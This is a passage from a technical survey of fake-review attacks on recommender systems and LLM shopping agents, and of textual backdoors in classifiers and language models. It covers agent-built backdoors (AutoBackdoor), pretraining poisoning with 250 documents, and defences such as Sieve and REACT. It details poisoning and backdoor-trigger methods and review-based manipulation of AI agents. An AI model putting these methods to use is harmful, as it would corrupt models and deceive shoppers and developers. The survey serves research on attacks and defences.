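Chiang and colleagues attacked three recommenders: DeepCoNN, which predicts ratings from review text alone; NRCMA, which uses an attention mechanism to weigh reviews and words; and RMG, which represents users and products as a graph. They used data from Yelp and three Amazon categories. In each test, they added one generated review to each of 500 products and measured the prediction shift among users who had not rated the product.

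The baselines for ARG were copied five-star reviews and two older methods, TextBugger and HotFlip, which alter a few words or characters in such a review. HotFlip was the best of these three baselines in every test. The table gives ARG's prediction shift in stars, with HotFlip's in brackets.

| Recommender | Musical instruments | Video games | Office products | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoNN | 0.363 (0.035) | 0.431 (0.019) | 0.290 (0.026) | 0.228 (0.030) |
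| NRCMA | 0.084 (0.055) | 0.084 (0.041) | 0.052 (0.037) | 0.087 (0.052) |
| RMG | 0.091 (0.055) | 0.192 (0.078) | 0.037 (0.020) | 0.079 (0.026) |

ARG won all twelve comparisons, even though HotFlip uses the recommender's gradients, which a black-box attacker wouldn't have. The margin was large on DeepCoNN, where a single generated review of a musical instrument shifted the predicted rating about 30 times as much as a copied five-star review. Predicted ratings from NRCMA and RMG shifted much less, usually by under a tenth of a star, because these models also rely on stored representations of each user and product, which a new review doesn't alter. A shift that small may or may not lift a product past a close rival, and Chiang and colleagues did not measure rankings.

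In all of these results, the fake review takes effect at prediction time, without any retraining. If a shop checks its data only before scheduled retraining, a fake review can therefore affect recommendations until then. Chiang and colleagues left out recommenders that predict only from stored representations, since those ignore new reviews until they are retrained. This delay protects such systems from the attack but also makes them slow to reflect reviews that report a product defect.

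### Readers and detectors

Fifty-three people from a university, 12 of them with research experience in language processing or deep learning, rated reviews from 1 to 5. Copied human reviews averaged 4.00 for fluency and 3.47 for informativeness, while ARG's averaged 4.03 and 3.98. ARG combines details from several customers' reviews, so it isn't surprising that its reviews were rated more informative than a single customer's. But nobody asked the participants whether a review was fake, so the study is good evidence that the text reads well but little evidence about whether a suspicious moderator would let it through.

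ARG's reviews may even be more informative than genuine ones. For musical instruments, words that describe product features made up 14.3% of the reviews ARG wrote against DeepCoNN, compared with 10.8% of genuine reviews. A detector could look for that excess, but an attacker could just as easily train the generator to avoid it.

Chiang and colleagues also ran 500 reviews of each type through a classifier designed to recognise GPT-2's writing. It wrongly flagged 31.4% of the genuine reviews as machine-written. Of the reviews from the full version of ARG, it flagged 55% of those written against NRCMA, 58% of those written against RMG and 83.2% of those written against DeepCoNN. The reviews that moved ratings most were the easiest to catch. But a shop could hardly use this detector, because if 10 of its 1,000 reviews were fakes written against DeepCoNN, the detector would flag about 8 of them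 along with 311 genuine ones.

In a further test, ChatGPT judged 49 out of 50 ARG reviews to be human-written. When it saw an ARG review beside a genuine one, it judged both to be human-written in 46 out of 50 cases. Because ChatGPT accepted nearly everything, we can learn little about ARG from these results. These tools also date from 2023 or earlier, and ARG's text comes from a small model of the same period, so we can't use the 45% or the 49 out of 50 to predict how well current detectors would catch current fakes.

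### Training the recommender on the fakes

Defenders can also use the generator. Chiang and colleagues added ARG's fake reviews to the products in the training set and retrained each recommender to predict the true ratings despite these reviews. This teaches the recommender to rely less on words like "perfect" and "love".

For musical instruments, the defence cut the shift caused by the full version of ARG from 0.363 to 0.005 stars on DeepCoNN, from 0.084 to 0.001 on NRCMA and from 0.091 to 0.030 on RMG. Ordinary predictions stayed as accurate as before, with DeepCoNN's mean squared error going from 0.868 to 0.866. The defence also worked against the copied and reworded reviews, which were not used in training. It worked least well when the training examples were fluent and the attack was not. After DeepCoNN was trained on reviews from the generator with shift and fluency rewards, the strings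 of praise words still shifted its predictions by 0.326 stars, down from 0.670. On Yelp, the defence reduced every shift by at least 66%.

A determined attacker would respond by training a new generator against the hardened recommender. Chiang and colleagues don't report trying this, so their figures measure resistance to known attacks. The defender could then harden the recommender again, and each round would presumably leave fewer exploitable words. It is an open question whether this process converges on a recommender that is hard to fool.

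### What the attacker would need

ARG is a black-box attack, so it needs only the recommender's predictions, but it needs many of them. Suppose a shop has 900 products and 1,429 users, a typical size for the research version of the musical-instruments data. If each product came up once in each of ARG's five training passes, and the recommender scored both the sampled review and the default one for every user, the attacker would need 9,000 trial reviews and nearly 13 million predicted ratings.

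Training against a simulated recommender takes only computing time. On a live site, the attacker would have to post the trial reviews publicly and somehow read the ratings predicted for other people's accounts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, call the need for regular feedback "impractical for most RSs" (recommender systems). An insider or a company testing its own system could get that feedback. An outsider could only train against a local imitation and hope that the generated reviews also work on the real system. That may not work, since the most effective words differed even between product categories, and Chiang and colleagues report no test of a generator trained on one recommender and used on another.

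### Is reinforcement learning still needed?

Later attacks get their feedback from other sources. *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (Oh, Verma and Kumar, 2024) studies sellers who rewrite their own product descriptions. In the black-box version, the attacker trains a local copy of the recommender to reproduce the original's scores, and has full access to the copy, including its gradients. During training, the method uses numerical representations of descriptions instead of generating words. This makes the ranking objective differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent is enough. The paper also compares this finetuning with prompting a larger language model with a few successful examples. Finetuning promoted products somewhat more, but prompting produced more fluent text.

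R-Trojan also uses local substitutes. *Review-Incorporated Model-Agnostic Profile Injection Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first attack to add review text to fake user profiles. A finetuned GPT-2 model writes a review to match each fake rating. RAGAN, from the 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues, uses Gemini 1.5 Flash instead, without changing its weights. For each review, it retrieves three real ones as examples, favouring detailed reviews with the same star rating and products that look similar. A small network generates the ratings in each profile. A local recommender estimates how well the profiles promote the target product, a local detector estimates how suspicious they look, and both estimates are used to train the small network.

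Unlike ARG, R-Trojan and RAGAN poison training data. Their measure of success is the share of ordinary users who afterwards find the target product among their top ten recommendations. For musical instruments and DeepCoNN, the results were:

| Fake users, as a share of real ones | R-Trojan | RAGAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (about 7 accounts) | 12.2% | 33.2% |
| 1% (about 14 accounts) | 19.2% | 40.5% |
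| 3% (about 43 accounts) | 39.9% | 56.2% |

Without an attack, the share was zero. It is alarming that seven accounts reached a third of users, but the shop is tiny. At a large retailer, 0.5% of customers would be hundreds of thousands of accounts. On the Yelp data, which has more reviews per user, RAGAN's figure with 3% fake users was 26.0%.

In ablations of RAGAN, Yang and colleagues found that removing the three retrieved examples reduced the 56.2% figure to 40.6%. Keeping the examples but no longer optimising for promotion, so that the profiles only had to look inconspicuous, reduced it to 30.2%. A strong language model and good examples thus replace much of what reinforcement learning did for ARG's prose, but not the feedback about what the recommender responds to. RAGAN still gets that feedback from a model on the attacker's own computer.

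No experiment compares RAGAN with ARG directly. Yang and colleagues excluded ARG because it targets predicted ratings rather than top-ten lists, and the results reported for the two methods are not on a common scale. The evidence on stealth is also weak. Yang and colleagues report lower perplexity for RAGAN than for R-Trojan and show plots in which fake profiles overlap with real ones, but the plots use representations from the same detector that RAGAN was trained to evade. They did not test RAGAN against an independent detector or human readers.

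A third design uses language models to plan the campaign. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents AGAS, in which one coordinating agent directs a group of fake accounts. The coordinator checks where the target product appears in the recommendations its own accounts receive, and changes their behaviour when progress stalls or the platform seems to be discounting their ratings. An outsider could collect this kind of feedback, so it is a more plausible basis for an attack than ARG's millions of predictions.

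In one test, AGAS put an unpopular film in the top ten for 4.0% of test users, compared with 1.3% for PoisonRec, an older attack that uses reinforcement learning, and 0.2% without any attack. AGAS needed no training and took about 24 minutes to get the target into the top ten, whereas methods that learn a policy or a generator needed hours. However, AGAS injects ratings and no review text, so the result bears on reinforcement learning as a way to choose which products a fake user should rate, and not directly on its use for writing reviews. AGAS also depends on a recommender that absorbs the new ratings between rounds, since its coordinator would otherwise have nothing to react to.

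On this evidence, an attacker no longer needs reinforcement learning to write fluent reviews. Writing effective ones requires some form of feedback, but reinforcement learning is only one way to use it. Reinforcement learning keeps an advantage when the score comes from a system that the attacker can query freely but can't compute gradients through or imitate well. It can also find strings that no prompt would suggest, such as ARG's lists of praise words. A human reader would reject those reviews, so this advantage may matter more to a company testing its own recommender than to a fraudster.

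### Reviews aimed at AI agents

DeepCoNN dates from 2017 and NRCMA from 2021, and shops now also use language models to rank products and recommend them in conversation. In *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, Wang, Cui and colleagues conclude that recommenders built on language models are especially vulnerable to manipulated item text. An attacker can refine such text without changing the generator's weights. In one of the attacks that *GEO-Bench* (2026) tests, a language model writes a short addition to a product description, is given the product's new rank, and tries again. The rank serves the same purpose as ARG's reward, but the model receives it as a sentence in the prompt. *SCI-Defense* (2026) also assumes an attacker who can query a ranking model while revising a listing, and the attacks it studies include invented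 first-person testimonials.

Recommenders built on language models seem to share the weakness that ARG found in older ones. For *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected 131,459 reviews of 2,085 products from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. Only about 20% of the review text they sampled described concrete features, and the rest was general praise, emotion and similar content. They took the product that a language model ranked last and added a sentence of praise, with no information about the product, to some of its reviews. With both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5, the product rose in the ranking as they altered more reviews. A real merchant can't edit customers' reviews and would have to post new ones, so the experiment measures the models' sensitivity to repeated praise more than the success of a practical attack.

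Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, has one part that widens the search for products and another, Sieve, that deals with manipulated reviews. Sieve uses a language model to extract claims about specific features, such as "the battery lasts all day", and discards everything else, including empty praise. It then merges claims that mean the same thing and records only whether each one occurs, so repeating a claim in different words adds nothing to the record.

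With empty praise added to every review, the last-ranked product rose by only 2 places when the full defence was in use. When Hou and colleagues kept the extraction but removed the merging, it rose by 13 places with GPT-5.5 and 17 with Qwen3.5. Invented claims about specific features were harder to stop:

| Share of reviews with an invented claim | GPT-5.5, no defence | GPT-5.5, Sieve | Qwen3.5, no defence | Qwen3.5, Sieve |
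|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 places | 10 places | 18 places | 12 places |
| 60% | 28 places | 13 places | 33 places | 14 places |
| 100% | 40 places | 14 places | 44 places | 16 places |

Sieve doesn't check whether a claim is true. Most of its benefit comes from stopping repetition, so it helps a great deal against an attacker who plants many claims but little against one who plants a few. It also increases the number of tokens (word fragments that language models process) used per request from about 87,000 to 150,000, although a shop could prepare the summaries in advance.

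A few false claims about safety may be enough to sway an AI agent's choice. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) planted reviews that accused rival businesses of a safety hazard and recommended the attacker's business. Language models helped to write the reviews from fixed templates, with no reward or optimisation. The reviews made up a quarter of those on the page and contained no instructions to the agent. The agents chose the attacker's business for 60.4% of queries, compared with 66.0% when the planted text contained injected commands and 6.8% when it was merely positive. The last figure is consistent with Hou and colleagues' findings, because praise may lift a product from the bottom of a list without making it the first choice. The safety reviews succeeded in 86.5% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 22.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

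Zendel and colleagues reduced the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6% by instructing the agent to look for independent support before it rejects a business on safety grounds. They tested this only against an attacker who didn't know about the rule. An attacker who knew about it could post the same accusation from several accounts, and the agent would have to judge whether those accounts were independent.

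That rule would be awkward to combine with Sieve, which would keep a false safety claim because it concerns a specific feature, but discard the number of people who made it. An agent with only Sieve's summary could not distinguish one planted complaint that a toaster catches fire from 200 genuine ones. An agent that needs both protections would have to record the number of independent sources beside each merged claim.

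## Backdoors whose trigger is machine-written text

Early textual triggers are easy to find once a defender knows what to look for. Dai and Chen inserted the same sentence into every poisoned review, so a search for repeated sentences would expose it. Using an odd word as the trigger makes the text less fluent, so perplexity filters can detect it. An attacker can avoid both problems by rewriting the whole text, and the poisoned examples then needn't share a phrase. The trigger is instead a property of the wording, such as a style or the statistical traces that a particular language model leaves in its output.

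One complaint about a toaster can carry each kind of trigger:

| Kind of trigger | The complaint |
|---|---|
| None | The toaster is slow and its lever sticks. |
| Odd word | The toaster is slow and its walrus lever sticks. |
| Inserted sentence | The toaster is slow. It was cloudy on delivery day. Its lever sticks. |
| Several common words | The toaster is rather slow and its lever often sticks too. |
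| Style | Verily, the toaster is slow, and its lever cleaveth to its place. |
| Paraphrase by a language model | The toaster takes a long time to heat up, and the lever tends to get stuck. |
| Continuation by a language model | The toaster is slow and its lever sticks. I have only had it for about a month. |

Any reader would notice the biblical style, but the last two versions have no distinctive feature a reader could point out. They work as triggers only if the same generator wrote all the poisoned examples and few of the clean ones.

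### A trigger added to a sentence's vector

*Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attempt to hide the trigger in the wording. Its generator, CARA, is an *autoencoder*, in which an encoder turns a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) and a decoder turns the vector back into a sentence. Training reduces the information about the label in the vector, and each label has its own decoder, so a positive review should stay positive even if the attacker changes the vector before decoding.

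To make a trigger, Chan and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the training reviews that contained a chosen word. For a sentence with vector *z* and a trigger *δ*, both of length 1, the poisoned vector is

*z′ = (z + λδ) / ‖z + λδ‖*

Here *λ* sets the trigger's strength, and the division brings the length back to 1. *λ* was usually set to 2. If *z* and *δ* are at right angles, the new vector has a similarity of 2/√5 (0.89) to the trigger and 1/√5 (0.45) to the original sentence. The decoder's output therefore mostly reflects the trigger. In one case, praise for a clever and funny man became a remark about good Asian food.

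The chosen words for Yelp reviews were "Asian" and "waitress". Chan and colleagues put positive reviews through CARA, an autoencoder, and relabelled the results as negative, which makes this a dirty-label attack. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker puts a new positive review through the same autoencoder. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against BERT, a pretrained language model that researchers often finetune as a classifier.

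People found the text much less convincing. Five raters judged 100 texts of each kind and found 96% of the original reviews natural, compared with 61% of the "waitress" reviews and 29% of the "Asian" ones. Chan and colleagues suggest that CARA learned the "waitress" concept better because 1,522 training reviews contained that word and only 420 contained "Asian".

Genuine customers also mention waitresses, so their praise could trigger this backdoor by accident. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed close to a clean classifier's, but only a small share of those reviews mention a waitress, so accidental triggering might barely affect that figure.

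CARA also attacked a harder task, classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the SNLI dataset, BERT trained with 10% poison labelled 99.6% of the triggered pairs as contradictions. However, a clean BERT gave 54.5% of them the same label, so the backdoor accounts for only the other 45 percentage points. The clean model's rate was probably this high because CARA's rewriting often broke the logical link between the sentences.

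### Rewriting and continuing with ready-made models

CARA needed a purpose-built network, but by 2023 anyone could use a chatbot to rewrite text. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced BGMAttack, which has ChatGPT reword negative reviews while keeping their sentiment and length, then relabels them as positive. ChatGPT's rewording is the only trigger. To activate the backdoor at test time, the attacker has the same model reword a new negative review under the same instructions.

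With about 15% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate against BERT was 90.2% on SST-2, a set of short extracts from film reviews, and between 99.4% and 99.5% on longer reviews from Amazon, Yelp and IMDb. The average over these four sentiment tasks is 97.14%. The paper's abstract gives 97.35%, which is the average over five datasets, including one of news articles, that Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported in an earlier version of *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*. On Amazon reviews, poisoning only 1% of the training data still produced a success rate of 92.4%.

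These figures probably overstate the backdoor's effect. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated sentiment as preserved in 78% to 96% of the rewritten reviews, depending on the dataset. If ChatGPT turned a complaint into praise by mistake, a clean classifier would label it positive too. The correction that Shen and colleagues recommend would require a clean classifier's predictions on the same rewritten reviews. The backdoor also noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary text in SST-2, from 91.9% to 86.4%.

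Li and colleagues got similar success rates with a summarising model, but that model cut the average IMDb review from about 230 words to 32, so the victim model may just have learned that short reviews are positive. The ChatGPT version is better evidence for a hidden trace, because they instructed ChatGPT to keep the length similar.

In *Backdoor NLP Models via AI-Generated Text* (Du, Ju and colleagues, 2024), GPT-2 adds a sentence or two to a short text instead of replacing it, and another model paraphrases longer texts. The attacker again gives the poisoned examples the wrong label, and later applies the same generator to new inputs. Continuations gave a high success rate at a poison rate of about 5%, whereas paraphrases needed about 40%. The paraphrasing model changed so little that its output was hard to tell from the original.

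To strengthen the trace, Du and colleagues finetuned the generator to give its text an *attribute*, such as a faint toxicity, that a classifier can recognise. The training minimises the sum of two losses:

*L = L_attr + L_fid*

The first loss falls as a fixed classifier becomes more confident that the generated text has the attribute. The second loss keeps the text fluent, much as the perplexity reward does in ARG, by rising as the generator's word probabilities move away from those of the original GPT-2. Unlike ARG, this method doesn't need reinforcement learning, because replacing each chosen word with a weighted blend of possible words lets the attacker calculate gradients through the attribute classifier.

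The attribute has to differ from the target label. If the generator made complaints sound positive, a classifier would be right to call them positive, even without a backdoor. Du and colleagues therefore used toxicity for sentiment tasks and positive sentiment for the others. With BERT, this raised the success rate from 96.7% to 99.2% on one set of offensive posts but lowered it from 97.8% to 96.6% on SST-2. The ordinary generator already exceeded 96% everywhere, which left little room for improvement.

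The attribute can also make the poison conspicuous. One continuation of a favorable film review switched abruptly to an invented murder involving two American politicians. Such a sentence may have low perplexity, but a person reading film reviews would surely notice it.

### Correct labels

A complaint labelled "positive" looks suspicious to anyone who reads it, however well the trigger is hidden. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) presents LLMBkd, an attack that removes this mismatch. GPT-3.5 rewrites training texts in a chosen style, which serves as the trigger, and makes their content fit the target label, so a film review labelled "positive" is mildly positive. At test time, the attacker has GPT-3.5 write a negative review in the same style to make the classifier label it positive.

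The style has to be distinctive for the attack to work well. With 1% poison on SST-2, the success rate was 96.7% for biblical English and 97.5% for the style of a sports commentator, but only 39.7% for rewriting with no specified style. An older style-transfer model reached 45.0% with biblical English. All four figures come from tests in which a clean classifier helped select the most useful poisoned texts.

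You et al. asked five graduate students to label the sentiment of 600 film-review texts. The students' majority label matched the intended one for 98 of the 100 biblical texts from LLMBkd, 97 of the 100 original texts, and 78 of those from the older style-transfer model. This shows that nearly all the labels on these LLMBkd texts were correct, but the researchers did not ask the students whether any text looked odd. An earlier attempt with paid online workers failed because their answers barely beat chance, even on the original reviews.

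BITE combines correct labels with word-level triggers. Instead of one rare word, Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, used many common words, each of which becomes slightly more typical of the target label. The attack measures this bias with a *z-score*:

*z(w) = (p(w) − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / f(w))*

Here *f(w)* is the number of training texts that contain the word *w*, *p(w)* is the share of those texts with the target label, and *p₀* is that label's share of the whole training set. Suppose half of a training set is positive, and the word "rather" occurs in 100 reviews, 50 of them positive, so its z-score is 0. If the attacker adds the word to 30 more positive reviews, 80 out of 130 are positive and the score rises to 2.6. If the attacker adds it to 50 instead of 30, the score rises to 4.1.

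BITE uses a language model to find places where each word could fit naturally, and discards any edit that changes the meaning too much. It picks the word that could reach the highest z-score, makes the edits for that word, and repeats the process with another. At test time, it goes through the list of chosen words in order and adds as many as it can to a new text.

The attacks compare as follows. The LLMBkd row is for biblical English, and the continuation row covers both versions of the generator.

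| Attack | Labels | Data | Poison rate | Success rate | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARA (2020) | Wrong | Yelp reviews, sentence pairs | 1% | Over 80% | 29% and 61% of Yelp texts natural, against 96% of originals |
| BITE (2022) | Correct | Film reviews; forum posts; tweets | 1% | 62.8%; 79.1%; 47.6% | Suspicion score of 0.61, against 0.57 for an older style attack (lower is better) |
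| LLMBkd (2023) | Correct | Film reviews; tweets; hate speech; news | 1% | 96.7%; 99.9%; 99.0%; 99.9% | Labels checked, but not stealth |
| BGMAttack (2024) | Wrong | Four sets of reviews | 15% | 90.2% to 99.5% | None |
| Continuations (Du and colleagues, 2024) | Wrong | Film reviews, news, offensive posts | About 5% gives a high rate | 96.6% to 100% | None |

There is little evidence on human readers. BGMAttack's paper mentions four "human cognition" tests, but these rely on perplexity, grammar-checking software and GPT-3.5's judgement, and the paper lists the need for independent human evaluation as a limitation. The two studies that asked people whether text seemed natural or suspicious, CARA's and BITE's, tested the weaker generators.

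### Why a classifier can learn what readers miss

A classifier trained on thousands of labeled reviews can add up many differences that are each too small for a person to notice when reading one review at a time for its meaning.

Suppose a certain turn of phrase occurs in 30% of a generator's reviews and 20% of human ones. Finding it in a review multiplies the odds that the generator wrote the review by 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. Its absence multiplies them by 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. Averaged over the generator's reviews, the logarithm of the odds rises by

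*0.3 × ln 1.5 + 0.7 × ln 0.875 ≈ 0.028*

One such feature is almost useless on its own. A hundred independent ones add up to about 2.8, or odds of about 17 to 1, while twenty add up to only 0.56, or odds of less than 2 to 1. Real features of a text overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but the effect of length may explain why BGMAttack did worse on SST-2, whose texts average 19 words, than on reviews several times as long.

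A control experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. When they changed the labels of negative reviews without rewording them, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell. When they had ChatGPT reword the same reviews before changing the labels, accuracy stayed much higher. The classifier must have been able to tell the reworded reviews from the rest, since otherwise the wrong labels would have reduced accuracy equally in both cases.

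The trace probably consists partly of ordinary word frequencies. Gupta and colleagues also built a defence, DeBITE, which deletes every word with a z-score above 3 from the training data. In the example above, it would delete "rather" after 50 insertions but not after 30. At a 5% poisoning rate on SST-2, DeBITE reduced BITE's success rate from 66.2% to 56.7%. It also reduced the success rate of an attack whose trigger is a rare sentence structure, from 49.9% to 33.9%, although that attack doesn't deliberately favour any word.

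The trace also depends on the generator's instructions. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write some poison as a linguistic expert and some with the language skills of a child. A backdoor trained on the expert rewrites of SST-2 succeeded on 90.2% of expert text but only 31.5% of childlike text. One trained on the childlike rewrites succeeded on 86.6% of childlike text and 52.1% of expert text. The classifiers had therefore learned more than how to recognize machine-written text in general.

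### Antidote examples

If a backdoor depends on a style predicting a label, a defender can break that correlation with REACT, a defence from You et al. After catching an attack and identifying its style, the defender generates texts in that style with other labels, adds these *antidote examples* to the training data and retrains the model.

On SST-2, which has 6,920 training texts, a poison rate of 1% means about 69 poisoned texts. You et al. used 0.8 antidotes per poisoned text, or about 55 here. Before the defence, all 69 biblical reviews are labelled positive. The antidotes add 55 biblical reviews labelled negative, so 69 out of 124, or 56%, are now positive, and the style barely predicts the label. The table shows LLMBkd's success rate before and after the defence.

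| Data | Biblical style, before | After | Plain rewriting, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 96.7% | 50.7% | 39.7% | 21.7% |
| Offensive tweets (HSOL) | 99.9% | 4.8% | 85.4% | 20.6% |
| Hate speech (ToxiGen) | 99.0% | 25.8% | 50.3% | 15.5% |
| News (AG News) | 99.9% | 37.7% | 96.1% | 32.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary text did not noticeably fall. REACT usually beat the five older defences in the same tests. A clustering method cut the attack's success rate to 17.6% on news in the biblical style, but did nothing against the same attack on tweets.

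REACT can't prevent the first attack, because it needs examples of the trigger. A defender can easily name and imitate a biblical style, but plain rewriting is much harder to identify. The defender would have to guess which model the attacker used and what instructions it received. BGMAttack's trigger carried over poorly from one set of instructions to another, so antidotes based on a wrong guess might not help much.

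### When ordinary text is machine-written too

BGMAttack relies on machine-written text being rare unless the attacker supplies it. The four datasets behind its main results all date from before ChatGPT, so its accuracy on ordinary text was measured on reviews that people wrote. A shop's customers may now use a chatbot to tidy up their complaints, which could trigger the backdoor by accident.

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 complaints, 300 of which customers have polished with a chatbot. Their instructions will differ from the attacker's, so the rates of 31.5% and 52.1% from the experiment with two sets of instructions are a better guide than 97%. At those rates, the classifier would label between 94 and 156 of the 300 complaints positive, whereas a clean classifier with an 8% error rate would mislabel about 24. This estimate is rough because the experiment used the same version of ChatGPT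 throughout, and text from other models might trigger the backdoor less often. Even so, the shop would probably notice so many complaints being labeled positive. A test on recent reviews could expose the problem that a test on an old benchmark would miss.

Machine-written text in the training data has the opposite effect, because honestly labelled examples counteract the poisoned ones. Suppose a training set contains 1,500 reworded complaints that an attacker has labelled "positive" and 2,000 complaints that customers wrote with a chatbot and that are correctly labelled "negative". Only 43% of the machine-written complaints (1,500 of 3,500) are then labelled positive. A classifier that can't distinguish the attacker's text from the customers' would do best to label such complaints negative, and the backdoor would fail. The backdoor is therefore most likely to fire by accident when the training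 data predates widespread chatbot use but the inputs are recent.

LLMBkd's results on ToxiGen, a dataset that a language model wrote, offer some indirect evidence that a machine's ordinary style is a poor trigger when the surrounding text is also machine-written. Plain rewriting succeeded in only 50.3% of cases there, compared with 99.0% for biblical English. But plain rewriting did even worse on SST-2, which people wrote, so the origin of the data can't be the whole explanation. A direct test would plant the same backdoor in several training sets with different shares of clean machine-written text.

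Machine-written text with no distinctive style is the hardest trigger to notice and, as chatbots spread, the most likely to activate the backdoor by accident. An attacker can make accidents less likely by choosing a rarer style or training a generator to write with an unusual attribute, but a reader or filter might notice either one.

### Instruction-tuned language models

The attacks from 2020 to 2024 are now mostly of historical interest because they mainly targeted BERT and similar classifiers. The largest model attacked was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, on which BGMAttack averaged 92.2%. Chatbots write answers instead of choosing labels, and developers often finetune them on examples that another language model wrote. Machine-written text is normal in such data, so it would make a useless trigger.

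In *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind BGMAttack), an AI agent runs the whole attack, but the trigger is an ordinary phrase. The agent first proposes a phrase that suits the topic, then writes questions containing it and answers that show the target behaviour. A reviewing step accepts each example, sends it back for revision up to three times, or discards it. Finally, the agent starts the finetuning. For 100 poisoned examples, the process took about 21 minutes and cost roughly 30 cents in computing time.

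The main tests mixed poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. In one task, an everyday phrase about quick meals was meant to make the model recommend McDonald's. In the other, the model was meant to claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company. The table gives the success rates for three models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

| Poisoned examples | Recommendation: Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | False claim: Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
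|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.7% | 46.3% | 30.8% | 25.5% | 60.8% | 13.1% |
| 50 | 66.1% | 74.1% | 62.8% | 90.2% | 100% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 89.0% | 92.8% | 82.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 43.7% |
| 200 | 96.3% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 98.3% | 100% | 63.1% |

A clean model would often mention McDonald's when asked about quick meals, so the recommendation figures may partly reflect the chain's fame. The false claim is a better test, because hardly any clean model would make it. On that test, Qwen2.5 resisted the attack far better than the other two models.

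Li and colleagues also used OpenAI's finetuning service to train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on their data without access to the weights. The recommendation attack succeeded in 99.9% of cases on GPT-4o with 200 poisoned examples, and in 47.1% of cases on GPT-4o mini with 10.

Handmade triggers often worked as well or better, so the main advantage of AutoBackdoor's agent is that its text is inconspicuous. In the recommendation task, GPT-4 as a detector flagged only 5% to 8% of AutoBackdoor's prompts, compared with 40% to 70% for the subtler handmade attacks and nearly 100% for the crudest. But the agent had already used another model from the same company to revise or discard examples that looked unnatural, so the low detection rate is not surprising. People might judge the text differently.

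The backdoor was difficult to remove. After Llama 3.1 had learned from 200 poisoned examples, further finetuning on clean data left a success rate of 73.5% for the recommendation and 68.8% for the false claim. The least effective defence left rates of 89.8% and 93.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that agent-made backdoors are harder to remove than handmade ones, but their figures are mixed. For the recommendation attack, the same finetuning left four handmade versions with success rates between 70.5% and 78.7%, a range that includes the agent-made version's 73.5%.

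Accidental triggering is less of a problem for this attacker than for one using BGMAttack, since every hungry user who sets off the backdoor sees the recommendation. But a tester who asks ordinary questions about the topic will also set it off, and may notice the repeated recommendation.

The attack worked less well on a longer and more complicated task. Li and colleagues tried to make the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model recommend acceptance for any scientific paper that contained a trigger phrase. When they trained the model on poisoned data alone, the success rate stayed below 23%. When they first taught the model to write normal reviews, the rate reached 56%, but only with half of the data poisoned. They suggest that a short phrase has less influence when a whole paper surrounds it.

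## How much poisoned text a language model needs to learn a backdoor

AutoBackdoor's recommendation attack succeeded at least 94% of the time with 200 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones. If the developer had used 100,000 clean examples, the attacker would need 20,000 poisoned ones if success depends on their share of the data (one sixth), but 200 would still be enough if it depends on their number. Which of these holds matters most in pretraining, where datasets run to hundreds of billions of tokens and an outsider can write only a limited number of web pages.

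Most early experiments can't separate the two hypotheses because they changed the count and the rate together. For example, Dai and Chen's 50, 100 and 200 poisoned reviews made up 0.5%, 1% and 2% of a training set of fixed size. A proper test has to hold the count fixed and increase the amount of clean data.

### The same 250 documents in ever larger datasets

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran that test on models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They pretrained each model from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed computing budget, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data.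 They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because it can be measured straight after pretraining, whereas a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can be measured only once the model has learned to refuse. They appended the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded how much the perplexity of the output rose. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

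The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. The same calculation for the other model sizes shows how much the two hypotheses differ. The third column uses a rate of 0.1%, which an earlier study of pretraining poison had assumed.

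| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% rate | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% |

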